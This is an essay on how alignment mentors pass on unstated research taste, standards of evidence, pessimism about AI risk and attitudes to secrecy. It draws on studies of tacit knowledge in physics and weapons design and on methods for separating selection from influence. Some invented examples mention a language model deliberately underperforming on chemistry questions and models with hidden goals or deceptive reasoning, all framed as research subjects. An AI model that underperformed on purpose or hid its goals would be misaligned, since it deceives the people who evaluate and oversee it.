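# What AI alignment mentors pass on without saying it: research taste, standards of evidence, pessimism and attitudes to secrecy

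## What a mentor can pass on besides ideas

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to prevent catastrophe if they do not. Many people enter the field by working under a senior researcher, their mentor, for weeks or years in a fellowship, a doctorate or a first job. They learn techniques and arguments, most of which are also in papers. They also watch the mentor make decisions, and might learn a lot from them, as an invented but ordinary case illustrates.

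A mentee is studying a language model that fails some chemistry questions it seems able to answer, and she wants to know whether it is underperforming on purpose. She brings two experiments to the weekly meeting. In the first, she would spend a month training a small classifier on the model's internal activity to flag the suspicious failures, and report how often the classifier is right. In the second, she would spend two days reading a hundred of the failures, then deleting one sentence from the prompt to see whether they stop. The mentor picks the two-day experiment before she has finished describing it. "With the classifier you'd get a number and you wouldn't know what it meant," he says. They spend the rest of the hour on a bug in her code. At the end he tells her that if the effect is real, she should send him the write-up before she posts it anywhere.

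She might conclude from this that a quick test that could rule out an idea should come before a slower one, or that classifiers of this sort are not worth a month of anyone's time. She has also seen that her mentor is less impressed by a high accuracy score than by a sample read by hand and a change that makes the effect go away. He said nothing about danger, but he treated a month as a long time, so she may infer that he expects dangerous systems soon. She now knows that some results go through a private check before publication, but not whether he fears misuse, embarrassment or a rival group.

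A mentor may not mean to teach anything by a choice. He might make it only because the computing cluster is full that week. The mentee sees the choice and has to guess the rule behind it, and over many meetings her guesses may become habits that the two never discuss.

Those habits fall under four headings. Research taste is the intuitions that guide open-ended research decisions, such as which problem to choose and when to drop it. *Research Taste*, a short reference entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson on the forum LessWrong, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. Standards of evidence are what a researcher requires before treating a claim as established or a result as worth reporting. A risk outlook is a researcher's view of how likely and how avoidable an AI catastrophe is and how soon it would come, together with the attitude that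 goes with that view. Attitudes to publication and secrecy cover what a researcher shares, with whom, and what they hold back.

### Who mentors, and where

Fellowships are the most visible setting for mentoring. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, used the public project and mentor lists of four fellowships, MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. MATS, originally ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, pairs junior researchers with mentors for about three months, mostly in Berkeley and London. It planned its largest cohort so far for summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people applied, according to MATS's analysis *Stream–applicant matching*. By August 2026 MATS counted 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors, including researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research.

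Mentors leave some of their reasoning unsaid because they lack the time to explain it. A full-time fellow at MATS works 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks and can expect at least one hour a week with the mentor. At that minimum, they meet for 10 to 12 of the 400 to 480 hours the fellow works in the main programme. Many pairs have more contact than this, since they exchange messages between meetings, some mentors add group sessions, and fellows who win an extension continue for another 6 to 12 months. Still, a mentor who fully explained every decision in a one-hour meeting would cover only a few.

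Mentors also make many of their choices about projects before the fellow arrives. In one MATS stream, on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the project's direction and let the fellow choose the tactics. Researchers in the Anthropic stream pitch projects at the start, and fellows get about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Whoever pitched the project then becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its key milestones. Other streams give fellows a lot of freedom. Where the mentor draws up the list, though, the fellow doesn't see the ideas the mentor rejected, which would often teach them more than the ones on the list.

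In a doctorate, the same relationship lasts for years. MATS compares applying to its streams with applying to PhD supervisors, and its alumni have gone on to university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and Mila in Montreal. Inside AI companies, the mentor is usually a team lead or a senior colleague, and the mentee is an employee or a visitor. Some newcomers are well into their careers. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a paid placement of six weeks to six months at Anthropic for established technical leaders.

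Small nonprofits offer closer exposure to how researchers work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, for example, studies mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Its MATS fellows work in its offices and often see their mentor for two or three hours a week. They also typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work, so they pick up the group's way of working as well as their mentor's.

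People move between these settings, and mentees become mentors. MATS gives the example of Johannes Treutlein, who worked in 2022 under Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began a doctorate at CHAI, and has been at Anthropic since 2024. Nina Panickssery, another of Hubinger's fellows, also joined Anthropic and has since mentored several cohorts of her own. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), has alone mentored about 60 MATS fellows. They may not have picked up any of Nanda's research taste, but if they did, one researcher's quirks could become common across a subfield.

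### Tacit knowledge

The mentee might be absorbing what is usually called tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not stated, and perhaps cannot fully state. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." For example, a cyclist knows how to stay upright but may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how it happens.

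Polanyi's explanation distinguishes two ways of being aware of something. A person can attend to it directly, or rely on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular adjustments, and turning full attention to the adjustments would spoil the ride. Polanyi thought that intellectual skills have the same structure, and his examples come from medicine and biology. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but has to learn to recognise the disease at the bedside, by practising under a teacher's guidance. An experienced doctor relies on a pattern of faint signs, many of which the doctor could not list, while attending to the illness they indicate.

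This also explains why teaching a skill takes more than stating it. A teacher can point at instances, and the pupil must work out what they have in common. Polanyi describes this as a gap that the pupil has to bridge by an intelligent effort, and a pupil who does so has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. The mentor who picks the two-day experiment is pointing at an instance. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces a passage in which Polanyi goes further, saying that an apprentice who imitates a master picks up even rules that the master does not consciously know.

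Polanyi also applied the idea to research. In *Logic of Tacit Inference*, he argues that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and that no firm rules exist for verifying or refuting a proposed solution. He was writing about science in general, long before alignment research existed, but his claims correspond closely to research taste and standards of evidence.

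The sociologist Harry Collins, who came to the subject by studying how scientists learn to build lasers, thinks Polanyi made it more mysterious than it is. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates three things that go under the one name:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words if someone made the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what a body can do without its owner being able to describe how, like balancing on a bicycle.
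- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, like the rules of a language, and a person acquires it only by living among the people who have it.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or the expert may not realise what the learner needs to know. Collins holds that somatic knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, can also in principle become explicit, since science can describe what the body is doing even if the cyclist cannot. But nobody can foresee a way of making collective knowledge explicit. One of his examples is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on the standards of the people who eat bread.

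The four things a mentor might pass on can be assigned only roughly to these three kinds, which Collins insists usually occur together.

Research taste most resembles somatic knowledge, although little about it is bodily. The mentor's instant choice is a trained response, like the cyclist's correction or the doctor's diagnosis, and he cannot easily list its parts. Some of it will be merely relational, meaning that he could have explained it but didn't. This would be true if he picked the short experiment because two earlier fellows had each lost a month to classifiers.

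Standards of evidence are closest to collective knowledge. A researcher can write down a rule such as "always compare against a simple baseline", but the rule doesn't specify how simple the baseline should be, how many comparisons to make, or when a result is solid enough to show people. Those judgments belong to a community, and two groups of competent researchers can settle on different ones.

The beliefs in a risk outlook are mostly relational, because a mentee can ask how likely the mentor thinks catastrophe is, and why. The mood around those beliefs is harder to ask about. A newcomer learns from the group what counts as alarmist or complacent, and which jokes about the end of the world are in good taste, so this part leans towards the collective.

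Attitudes to publication and secrecy are the clearest case of relational knowledge, because Collins himself uses secrets as his example of it. The mentor who wants to see the write-up first has a reason but hasn't given it. A complication peculiar to this subject is that the reason can be as sensitive as the result, because explaining why a result is dangerous may require describing the danger.

Collins points out that while relational knowledge stays unspoken, a learner has to get it the same way as the other kinds, through contact with someone who has it. So when a mentor leaves something unexplained, the mentee can't tell at first whether the mentor is unwilling to explain it, hasn't thought to, or can't. Asking is an easy way to find out, and an hour a week leaves some time for it.

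### Skills and attitudes

Calling all of this knowledge assumes that there is something to know. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins, Thornton (2013) observes that it is hard for tacit knowledge to be both tacit and knowledge. If we stress that it cannot be said, it becomes unclear that anyone knows anything, but if we spell out what the person knows, it is no longer tacit. Thornton's target is a philosophical theory, but the second condition is also a useful test for mentoring, because people silently pass on many things that are not knowledge, such as accents and anxieties.

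People can judge a skill by its results, whatever the teacher and pupil believe, though the results may come slowly. Cyclists fall off, doctors misdiagnose, and a researcher with poor taste spends years on projects that lead nowhere. An attitude doesn't necessarily face such a test. Pessimism can spread through a group because its senior members are gloomy, and optimism because they are cheerful, and either would spread just as well if it were mistaken.

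Research taste, standards of evidence, pessimism and attitudes to secrecy each tend to mix skill or judgment with attitude. A mentor who teaches a student to spot flaws in experiments may also pass on contempt for a whole style of research, which is an attitude even if it began as a fair judgment about some bad papers. Working out whether a published method would help an attacker takes skill, but a general reluctance to publish is an attitude that may or may not rest on such work. An outlook on risk includes a forecast, which can be right or wrong, and well or badly reasoned. Many researchers state it as a p(doom), their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People define the catastrophe differently and set different deadlines, so a figure means little without those details. The despair or calm a person feels about a figure of 20 per cent is separate from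 the forecast.

When a mentee finishes a fellowship sharing the mentor's research taste and pessimism, the mentor may have changed the mentee (transmission), or the two may have been alike before the mentoring began because they chose each other (selection). Mentors and mentees choose each other at MATS, where applicants to the empirical track take assessments that cover research taste and the final match uses rankings from both sides.

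A mentee can take on a mentor's judgments through deference, which means holding a view because someone trusted holds it, not because one has assessed the reasons. This is often sensible for a beginner. Polanyi thought that learning by example depends on it, since the apprentice has to follow the master's way of doing things before being able to explain why it works. When the judgment concerns a skill, practice then tests it. A mentee who runs a short experiment because her mentor said to will know within two days whether it was informative. If she also adopts his estimate that catastrophe is 40 per cent likely, she has no similarly quick way to test it.

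## How unwritten knowledge passes between scientists

Some of the clearest evidence that scientists pass on more than they write down comes from experimental physics, where it is easy to see whether a learner has succeeded, for example by checking whether a laser works.

### Copying a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that ran at ordinary atmospheric pressure. The laboratory had built the first one two years earlier and kept it secret. The device was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built one could make the simplest version in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how other laboratories learned to make it. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, five of them university departments and two run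 by the government. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped them.

Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a period of working there. People twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

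The published descriptions fell short partly because their authors held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Authors also left out things they didn't know a reader would need. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a circuit diagram that shows a wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode, while those who had only the diagram put it on the bench, and the longer wire stopped the laser from working.

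Scientists who visited a successful laboratory often failed too, at least at first. They went home, built a laser, couldn't get it to run, and had to telephone or go back. The experts did not fully understand their own device, and one of its developers told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. They could also pass on mistakes. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a laboratory that tried to follow the equations found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that more cooperation might have saved about six months and £2,000.

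The skill passed mostly between people who already had some connection. Collins drew 12 links through which it had spread, and 11 of them rested on earlier exchanges or some personal acquaintance. In one case, a member of one laboratory had been best man at the wedding of a member of the other. A Scottish laboratory got its information from Americans who had taken their doctorates under the same supervisor eight or ten years before, and one of the Scots described them as still part of the family.

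Collins chose this case because the unwritten part would be easy to see, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in science. He also conceded that a laboratory might reinvent the laser with no help. A better article might have helped more, and a later one included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. But the only group he knew was following it had begun by telephoning its authors.

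### Five reasons for leaving something unsaid

In the 1990s a similar problem held up physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors. They wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time after being struck, a property measured by its quality factor, or Q. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group in Glasgow finally repeated the Russian result.

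The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times how quickly the ringing fades. Almost any flaw in the setup drains energy and lowers the reading. In the summer of 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov came back in 1999, and after another week of work they got a reading of more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

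The leader of the Glasgow group said that, most of all, they had learned patience. When several runs in one morning gave the same value, they had been tempted to accept it, but Checkhov would go on for days, changing tiny details, before he believed a value. He also knew where to save effort. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run, and Checkhov halved that, because a poorer vacuum was good enough until the final measurement. He used very short threads of fine silk where they had used piano wire. He greased the silk with lard, or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some of the Glasgow physicists' skin turned out to be unsuitable for this, so the laboratory notebooks recorded whose grease was on which thread.

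Collins used the case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that experts leave unspoken, each for a different reason. The alignment examples below are invented.

- Concealed knowledge stays unspoken because the expert wants to keep the tricks of the trade, or because a journal has no room for them. Some builders of the TEA laser answered visitors' questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. As an illustration from alignment, a paper might report the prompt that got a model to reveal a hidden goal, and leave out the 40 prompts that did nothing. A mentee working beside the author would see all 40.
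- Mismatched salience means that the expert and the learner are paying attention to different details. The Moscow group's book had a diagram with a very short thread in it, but a reader could easily take it for a rough sketch. To illustrate, suppose a mentee can't reproduce a result and asks her mentor about the training settings. The real cause is a stray blank line in her prompts. He would have deleted it without thinking, and neither of them mentions it until he watches her work.
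- Ostensive knowledge is what an expert can show by pointing but can't put into words or pictures. A Glasgow physicist judged by eye whether the band of grease on the crystal was thick enough. An alignment illustration would be a mentor who can't define suspicious reasoning by a model, but can scroll through transcripts saying "this one, not that one".
- Unrecognised knowledge is something the expert does without realising that it matters. The learner copies it, and neither notices. For illustration, imagine a mentor who reads a sample of a model's answers before he looks at its score, only because the scores take a few minutes to load. This stops the score from colouring his reading. His mentee picks up the habit, and it helps her for a reason that neither of them knows.
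- Uncognised knowledge is an ability that people have without knowing how they do it, such as speaking their native language grammatically. Collins thinks it passes only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. He found none changing hands in the sapphire work, because both groups already shared the same broad scientific language. An illustration is a mentor who senses that an argument about deceptive models has gone wrong several minutes before he finds the faulty step. After a year of arguing with him, his mentee starts to do the same.

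The kinds overlap, and Collins puts the greasing of the thread under three of them. How much a mentee can learn by asking depends on the kind. A direct question may bring out concealed knowledge if the mentor is willing to answer. Asking is less useful for mismatched salience, because the mentee doesn't know which question to ask, and for unrecognised knowledge, because the mentor doesn't know the answer. She is more likely to pick up these two kinds by working beside the mentor than by describing her work in a weekly meeting.

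Scientists could also get the sapphire result without contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had reproduced the Russian values independently, using tungsten wire.

### Trusting before being able to judge

When Checkhov left Glasgow in 1998, he left the group a piece of sapphire that he said could give a very high value. The group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it and got no higher than about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and told them that this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that such a sequence would almost disprove a claim about the paranormal. But the Glasgow leader told Collins that he had never doubted Checkhov, because he had watched him at the apparatus for a week, and each time Checkhov said that a change would make things better or worse, he was right. The group had still not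 seen a high value itself, but its trust in Checkhov kept it trying until it did.

Polanyi thought every apprentice needs this kind of trust. "To learn by example is to submit to authority," he wrote (quoted in Veritas Journal). A beginner who insisted on understanding each step before copying it could never start, because understanding it takes some of the skill she lacks. Explicit rules don't remove the difficulty. Polanyi called the rules of an art maxims, and held that they can guide only someone who can fit them into a practical knowledge of the art (quoted in Front Porch Republic). For example, "Look at your data" is useful advice to someone who already has some idea of what to look for. In an essay on Polanyi, Crawford adds that the student submits in order to become independent later.

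A mentee who can't yet tell good habits from bad ones will pick up both, and her mentor can't warn her about habits he doesn't know he has. His success doesn't show that each of his habits is useful. For example, the advice about precise electrodes came from a laboratory with a working laser, but the laser showed only that the whole procedure worked, not that the precision was necessary.

The physicists found their mistakes because other people's crude electrodes worked and the Moscow notebooks had the true value for the crystal. The Glasgow group also kept experimenting with what Checkhov had taught them, and so discovered that only some people's skin would do. They trusted him enough to try his methods, then sorted them out by trial and error. A mentee can do the same with a habit such as reading outputs by hand. But if she absorbs the view that a whole line of research is hopeless, she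 will probably never work on it, and so may never find out that it isn't.

### What the mentee sees and what she infers

The Glasgow physicists worked out that they needed patience from what Checkhov did, not from a lecture. An alignment mentee has to learn the same way, from whatever she happens to see. She has at least five sources, and all the examples of them given here are invented.

She can watch her mentor make decisions and guess the rules behind them, as the mentee with the two chemistry experiments had to. But many rules fit any one choice, and she may not know the circumstances. For example, if he drops a project after one disappointing week, she might conclude that he gives up quickly on weak results, when he has heard that another group is about to publish the same thing. Seeing more decisions helps, and so does guessing what he will choose before he says it, because a wrong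 guess shows that her rule is wrong.

A mentor correcting a student's draft might change "we show" to "we find some evidence", ask for another comparison and cut a paragraph about implications. From these edits, the student forms an idea of how much evidence a claim needs. But the student can't tell from an edit alone whether the mentor was fixing an error, removing a phrase they dislike or trying to meet a word limit. Nor can the student tell whether the mentor approved the unchanged passages or didn't read them.

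A mentee notices what excites or bores her mentor. If he responds to one result with five questions at midnight and to another with "nice" two days later, she infers that the first is more important. She also enjoys the attention, so she may drift towards work that earns it without deciding that the work matters. But his enthusiasm depends on other things too, such as how tired he is and how close the result is to his own project. A finding can bore him because he has known it for years, even if nobody has published it.

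He tells stories about failure, such as the eight months his team spent on a detector for lying that had instead learned to detect long answers. From this story she takes a list of things to check and an idea of how long to persist. A physicist told Collins that starting a helium–neon laser takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. Collins concluded that learning to do something includes learning how hard it is, and suggested that papers should report how many attempts a result took. But a story describes only one case, and the teller has already chosen the moral. In alignment, stories also go out of date, since a method that failed on the models of 2022 may work on those of 2026.

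Finally, she infers from the names in his papers and reading lists who is reliable, and she may decide that the people he leaves out are not worth reading. Yet he might leave someone out because he hasn't come across their work, has quarrelled with them, or thinks everyone already knows it. Physicists passed on how to build the TEA laser mostly to people they had dealt with before, and researchers may also tend to cite people they know. This is the hardest of her inferences to check, because she can't easily notice that a name is missing if she has never heard it.

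A scientist who picks up unwritten knowledge from a mentor may not remember later where it came from. *The TEA Set* quotes a theoretical physicist who said that many people forget within six months who suggested an idea to them. The physicist was talking about ideas said aloud, and the source of something never said may be even harder to remember.

### How a practice survives imperfect copying

There are so many ways to misread a mentor that it is surprising a style of research can last more than a generation. *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge* (Miton and DeDeo, 2022) offers an explanation using a mathematical model, explored in simulations rather than with real pupils. Its main example is horse riding.

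They treat a practice as a list of "facets", each a choice between two ways of doing something, such as raising or lowering the hands. Some choices go well together and others clash, and a rider can feel the difference. The teacher corrects only a few facets. The learner adjusts the others until they fit with the ones the teacher has fixed, and with each other. The probability that she ends up with a particular pattern of choices is proportional to

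exp( β Σ r_ij σ_i σ_j + τ Σ t_i σ_i )

Here σ_i is her choice on facet i, written as +1 or −1. The number r_ij is positive if facets i and j work best when they match, and negative if they work best when they differ. The second sum covers only the facets the teacher corrects, and t_i is the teacher's instruction on each. β measures how sensitive the learner is to a bad fit, and τ measures how strongly the teacher's instructions bind her. Suppose there are only two facets, with r = 1, and the teacher fixes one of them. If we count the pair once and set β to 1, the learner is about seven times as likely to choose the matching option on the other facet as the clashing one. If β is 2, she is about 55 times as likely.

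In a simulated practice with 30 facets, about 70 per cent of learners reproduced all 30 exactly when the teacher corrected only four. The rest were about as likely to differ from the teacher on 20 facets as on three, because bad habits can also reinforce each other. Miton and DeDeo compared this with learners who copy each facet separately and make random errors. At the same average accuracy, nearly all of those learners came close to the teacher's practice, but almost none reproduced it exactly.

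They then ran the model over many generations, with seven learners at a time voting on which version to teach next. The practice could stay the same for hundreds of generations and then change suddenly into a quite different one. The replacement was usually worse and harder to teach, so more sudden changes tended to follow. The group recovered a lost practice only by accident.

If research works like this, a mentor could pass on a whole style in an hour a week. If he insisted only that his mentee read outputs by hand and run the quickest test first, she would soon find that she had to keep her datasets small and ask narrow questions, although he never mentioned either. Under this model, a few able mentees would also end up with a style very unlike their mentor's.

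The simulation makes the teacher's job easier than it is. The simulated teacher controls the chosen facets almost perfectly, and Miton and DeDeo picked those facets with a search that already knew the complete practice. A mentor has to guess which two or three corrections will bring the rest into line. The learner also needs feedback on the facets that nobody teaches. A researcher gets some feedback on her experiments, but very little on whether her estimate of the chance of catastrophe is right. She can feel whether her opinions fit together, but mistaken opinions can fit together very well. Even in the simulations, a practice with 30 facets had roughly a dozen stable versions, so a version can last without being the best one.

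### Whether mentor and mentee share one thing

In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), the philosopher Stephen Turner doubts that people who work alike have any single hidden thing in common, and Polanyi's tacit knowledge is one of his targets. He restates the argument in *Practice Then and Now* (2007). When people in a group behave alike, theorists say that they share a practice or a framework. For that to be literally true, the same thing must have got into each person's head. But people learn only from what they can see, hear and try out, and even explicit speech is prone to error. Copying something complicated and unspoken this way without error would be "little short of magical". Turner proposes instead that each person forms habits in response to training and experience. The training makes their performances similar, but that doesn't show that the habits behind them are the same.

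Two mentees of the same mentor might both prefer short experiments, one from a belief that researchers rarely learn anything from long ones, and the other because her fellowship ends in ten weeks. Anyone who watched them for those ten weeks would say that they had picked up the same taste, but if each had a year of funding, their choices would probably differ.

Collins replied to this kind of criticism in *What is Tacit Knowledge?*, a 2001 chapter. Some philosophers had called tacit knowledge an idle wheel, meaning that the term explains nothing. Collins answered that, as a sociologist, he had partly mastered the practices of the scientists he studied, and that going from incompetence to competence was a concrete achievement that needed a name. People could not gain this competence from books, but they sometimes could through long contact with those who had it.

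This defends the usefulness of the term, but doesn't show that everyone who becomes competent has acquired the same thing. Collins says he is not trying to settle the philosophers' debate. According to Turner's summary in *Introduction*, Collins also accepts in his later work that two things can do the same job with quite different internal causes. Collins and Turner still disagree about whether some knowledge belongs to a group rather than to its members. Besides the master baker, Collins's examples include a dancer who, to improvise well, must sense how far to depart from the steps before other people find it embarrassing. Turner (2013) answers in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* that how people understand and interpret one another can explain the same facts without collective knowledge.

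Turner's narrower point is the one that matters for mentoring, and it seems right. Miton and DeDeo weaken his claim that accurate transmission would need magic, since their learners reproduce a complicated pattern from a few corrections. But their facets are ways of behaving, so two learners who match on all 30 could still have different reasons for what they do. The best way to find out whether a mentee has her mentor's judgment or only his habits is to see how she handles a problem that is new to both of them.

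### When the people leave

Knowledge that passes only from person to person can disappear when a group breaks up. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this possibility in nuclear weapons design, in a 1995 article reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They interviewed designers at the American laboratories Los Alamos and Livermore, who had computer programs of up to a million lines, some of the world's fastest computers and the results of past nuclear tests. The designers insisted that they still needed judgment. The programs left out parts of the physics, and an experienced designer had a feel for which predictions to trust.

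One designer tried to put this judgment into a classified textbook but gave up. "It's too dynamic," he said. New designers learned by working with senior ones, who also reviewed their interpretations of simulations and experiments. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. Factory workers had unwritten knowledge too, because no specification was ever complete and they learned how to fill the gaps.

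The Soviet atomic bomb project was a rough test of how much documents can convey without people. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet physicists who set out to copy it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if the designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention.

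The comparison is imperfect. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The designers also had an interest in saying that nobody could replace them. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude bomb fairly quickly.

If a group of senior alignment researchers left the field, their papers and much of their code would remain. Their successors would lack what the weapons designers called judgment, such as a sense of which experimental results tend to fail when checked again. They could probably rebuild it faster than weapons designers could, because they can run an experiment in days, while nuclear tests were rare and expensive. But they would start with only what they had already absorbed, which may not be much after a single fellowship.

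## Telling a mentor's influence from like choosing like

When a mentee ends up sharing her mentor's outlook, selection is easy to mistake for influence, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 100 mentees, half of them pessimists about AI catastrophe and half optimists, choose between two mentors, one of each kind. If they chose by tossing a coin, about 50 would get a mentor who shared their outlook. If instead 80 per cent of each group choose the mentor who agrees with them, and the mentors then have no influence, 80 per cent of the pairs still agree a year later. If six of the 20 mismatched mentees come round to their mentor's view, 86 per cent of the pairs agree. Someone who compared this figure with a coin toss would credit the mentors with 36 percentage points, when they are responsible for six.

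In general, if a share s of mentees agree with their mentor at the start, and a share c of the others convert, the share who agree at the end is s + (1 − s)c. Very different values of s and c can give the same answer:

| Agree with their mentor at the start | Convert during the year | Agree at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 36 of the other 50 (72%) | 86 |
| 80 of 100 | 6 of the other 20 (30%) | 86 |
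| 86 of 100 | none of the other 14 | 86 |

A researcher who surveys the pairs only at the end can't tell which row is true. Surveying them at the start as well would help, but the researcher could still go wrong in three ways.

First, something else may change people's minds. Suppose the mentors have no influence, but an alarming new model turns 30 per cent of all the optimists into pessimists. Three of the pessimistic mentor's ten optimists convert, and so do 12 of the other mentor's 40. The pessimistic mentor may think he persuaded his three, although the same share converted under the other mentor.

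Agreement with mentors can also rise because some fellows leave. According to *Applying to MATS*, about 75 per cent of fellows continue into the extension, and the decision depends partly on the mentor's endorsement. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows agree with their mentors, and 64 of those 80 continue, compared with 11 of the other 20. About 85 per cent of the 75 who remain then agree with their mentors, although nobody has changed their mind.

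Finally, a mentor can influence mentees by preventing a change in outlook. If one mentee in ten would have switched outlook over the year without their mentor's influence, agreement would have fallen from 80 to 74 per cent. Mentors who prevented these switches would keep agreement at 80 per cent, and comparing the two surveys would wrongly suggest that they had no influence.

### An attitude nobody chose on

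Influence is easier to detect on a trait that people ignored when they chose each other. In the example, s would then be about 50 per cent, and later events would have to explain any agreement beyond that. In *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, Azoulay, Liu and Stuart (2017) applied this idea to academic biomedical scientists. They studied patenting, which they treated as evidence of a scientist's attitude to commercial work.

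A young scientist looking for a postdoctoral position cares about the research topic and the laboratory's location, and is much less likely to choose an adviser for his patents. Once she joins him, though, she is also exposed to his views on commercial science. Azoulay and colleagues call this kind of matching "partially deliberate". Using statistical and qualitative methods, they concluded that young scientists adopted their advisers' patenting behaviour and orientation towards commercial science.

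Patenting is related to research topic, so a scientist who chooses an adviser for his work on drugs will probably get one who patents. The scientist might have patented later whoever the adviser was. One of the two methods Azoulay and colleagues used to address this problem was inverse probability of treatment weighting, which gives more weight to people whose adviser was unusual for someone like them.

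An invented example shows how the weighting works. Suppose 100 young scientists work on drugs and 100 on basic biology. Of the drug researchers, 80 have an adviser who patents, but only 20 of the basic biologists do. Suppose also that advisers have no influence, and that 30 per cent of drug researchers and 10 per cent of basic biologists eventually patent something. Then 26 of the 100 scientists whose advisers patent will patent something themselves, against 14 of the 100 whose advisers don't, so having an adviser who patents would appear to nearly double the rate.

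To correct this, a researcher weights each scientist by one divided by her probability of having the kind of adviser she has. A drug researcher with a patenting adviser had an 80 per cent chance of having one, so she counts as 1.25 people. A basic biologist with a patenting adviser had a 20 per cent chance, so she counts as five. After weighting, the groups with and without patenting advisers each contain equal numbers of drug researchers and basic biologists. The rate of patenting is then 20 per cent in both groups, and the apparent influence disappears. In the real data, a link between adviser and advisee remained after weighting.

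Weighting can correct only for what someone has measured. A young scientist who secretly hoped to found a company might have looked for an adviser with the same ambition. The second method, instrumental variables, is meant to deal with such hidden motives. It needs something that affects which adviser a person gets but has no other connection with whether she patents. Suppose that patenting advisers have more vacancies in some years than in others. In those years 60 per cent of young scientists join one, against 40 per cent in other years, and 24 per cent of all young scientists later patent, against 20 per cent. The extra vacancies changed the adviser of 20 people in every 100 and produced four more patenters. So for the people whose adviser depended on the vacancies, a patenting adviser raised the probability of patenting by 4/20, or 20 percentage points. The calculation fails if the vacancies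 are linked to patenting in some other way, for example if they came from a boom in the drug industry that also encouraged patents.

Azoulay and colleagues make a good case that an attitude can pass from adviser to trainee when neither chose the other for it. But they measured behaviour, which a trainee can pick up in several ways. An adviser might persuade her that patents are respectable, show her how to file one, or introduce her to a lawyer. All of these are influence, but only the first changes her attitude. The evidence also comes from one science and from postdoctoral training, which may be an especially impressionable stage. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) found in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to biomedical trainees' success than graduate mentors did.

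### Students of future prizewinners

For skills, the same problem is that talented students go to talented mentors. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to get round it with records of 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published nearly 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including discipline, citations, number of students and university rank. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. The researchers looked only at students who had graduated before the prize, reasoning that the mentor could already do prizewinning work but applicants couldn't see it.

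The future prizewinners' students did much better in the long run. The abstract describes a twofold to fourfold difference, but the size depends a lot on whether one looks at the raw data or at the estimates after statistical adjustment:

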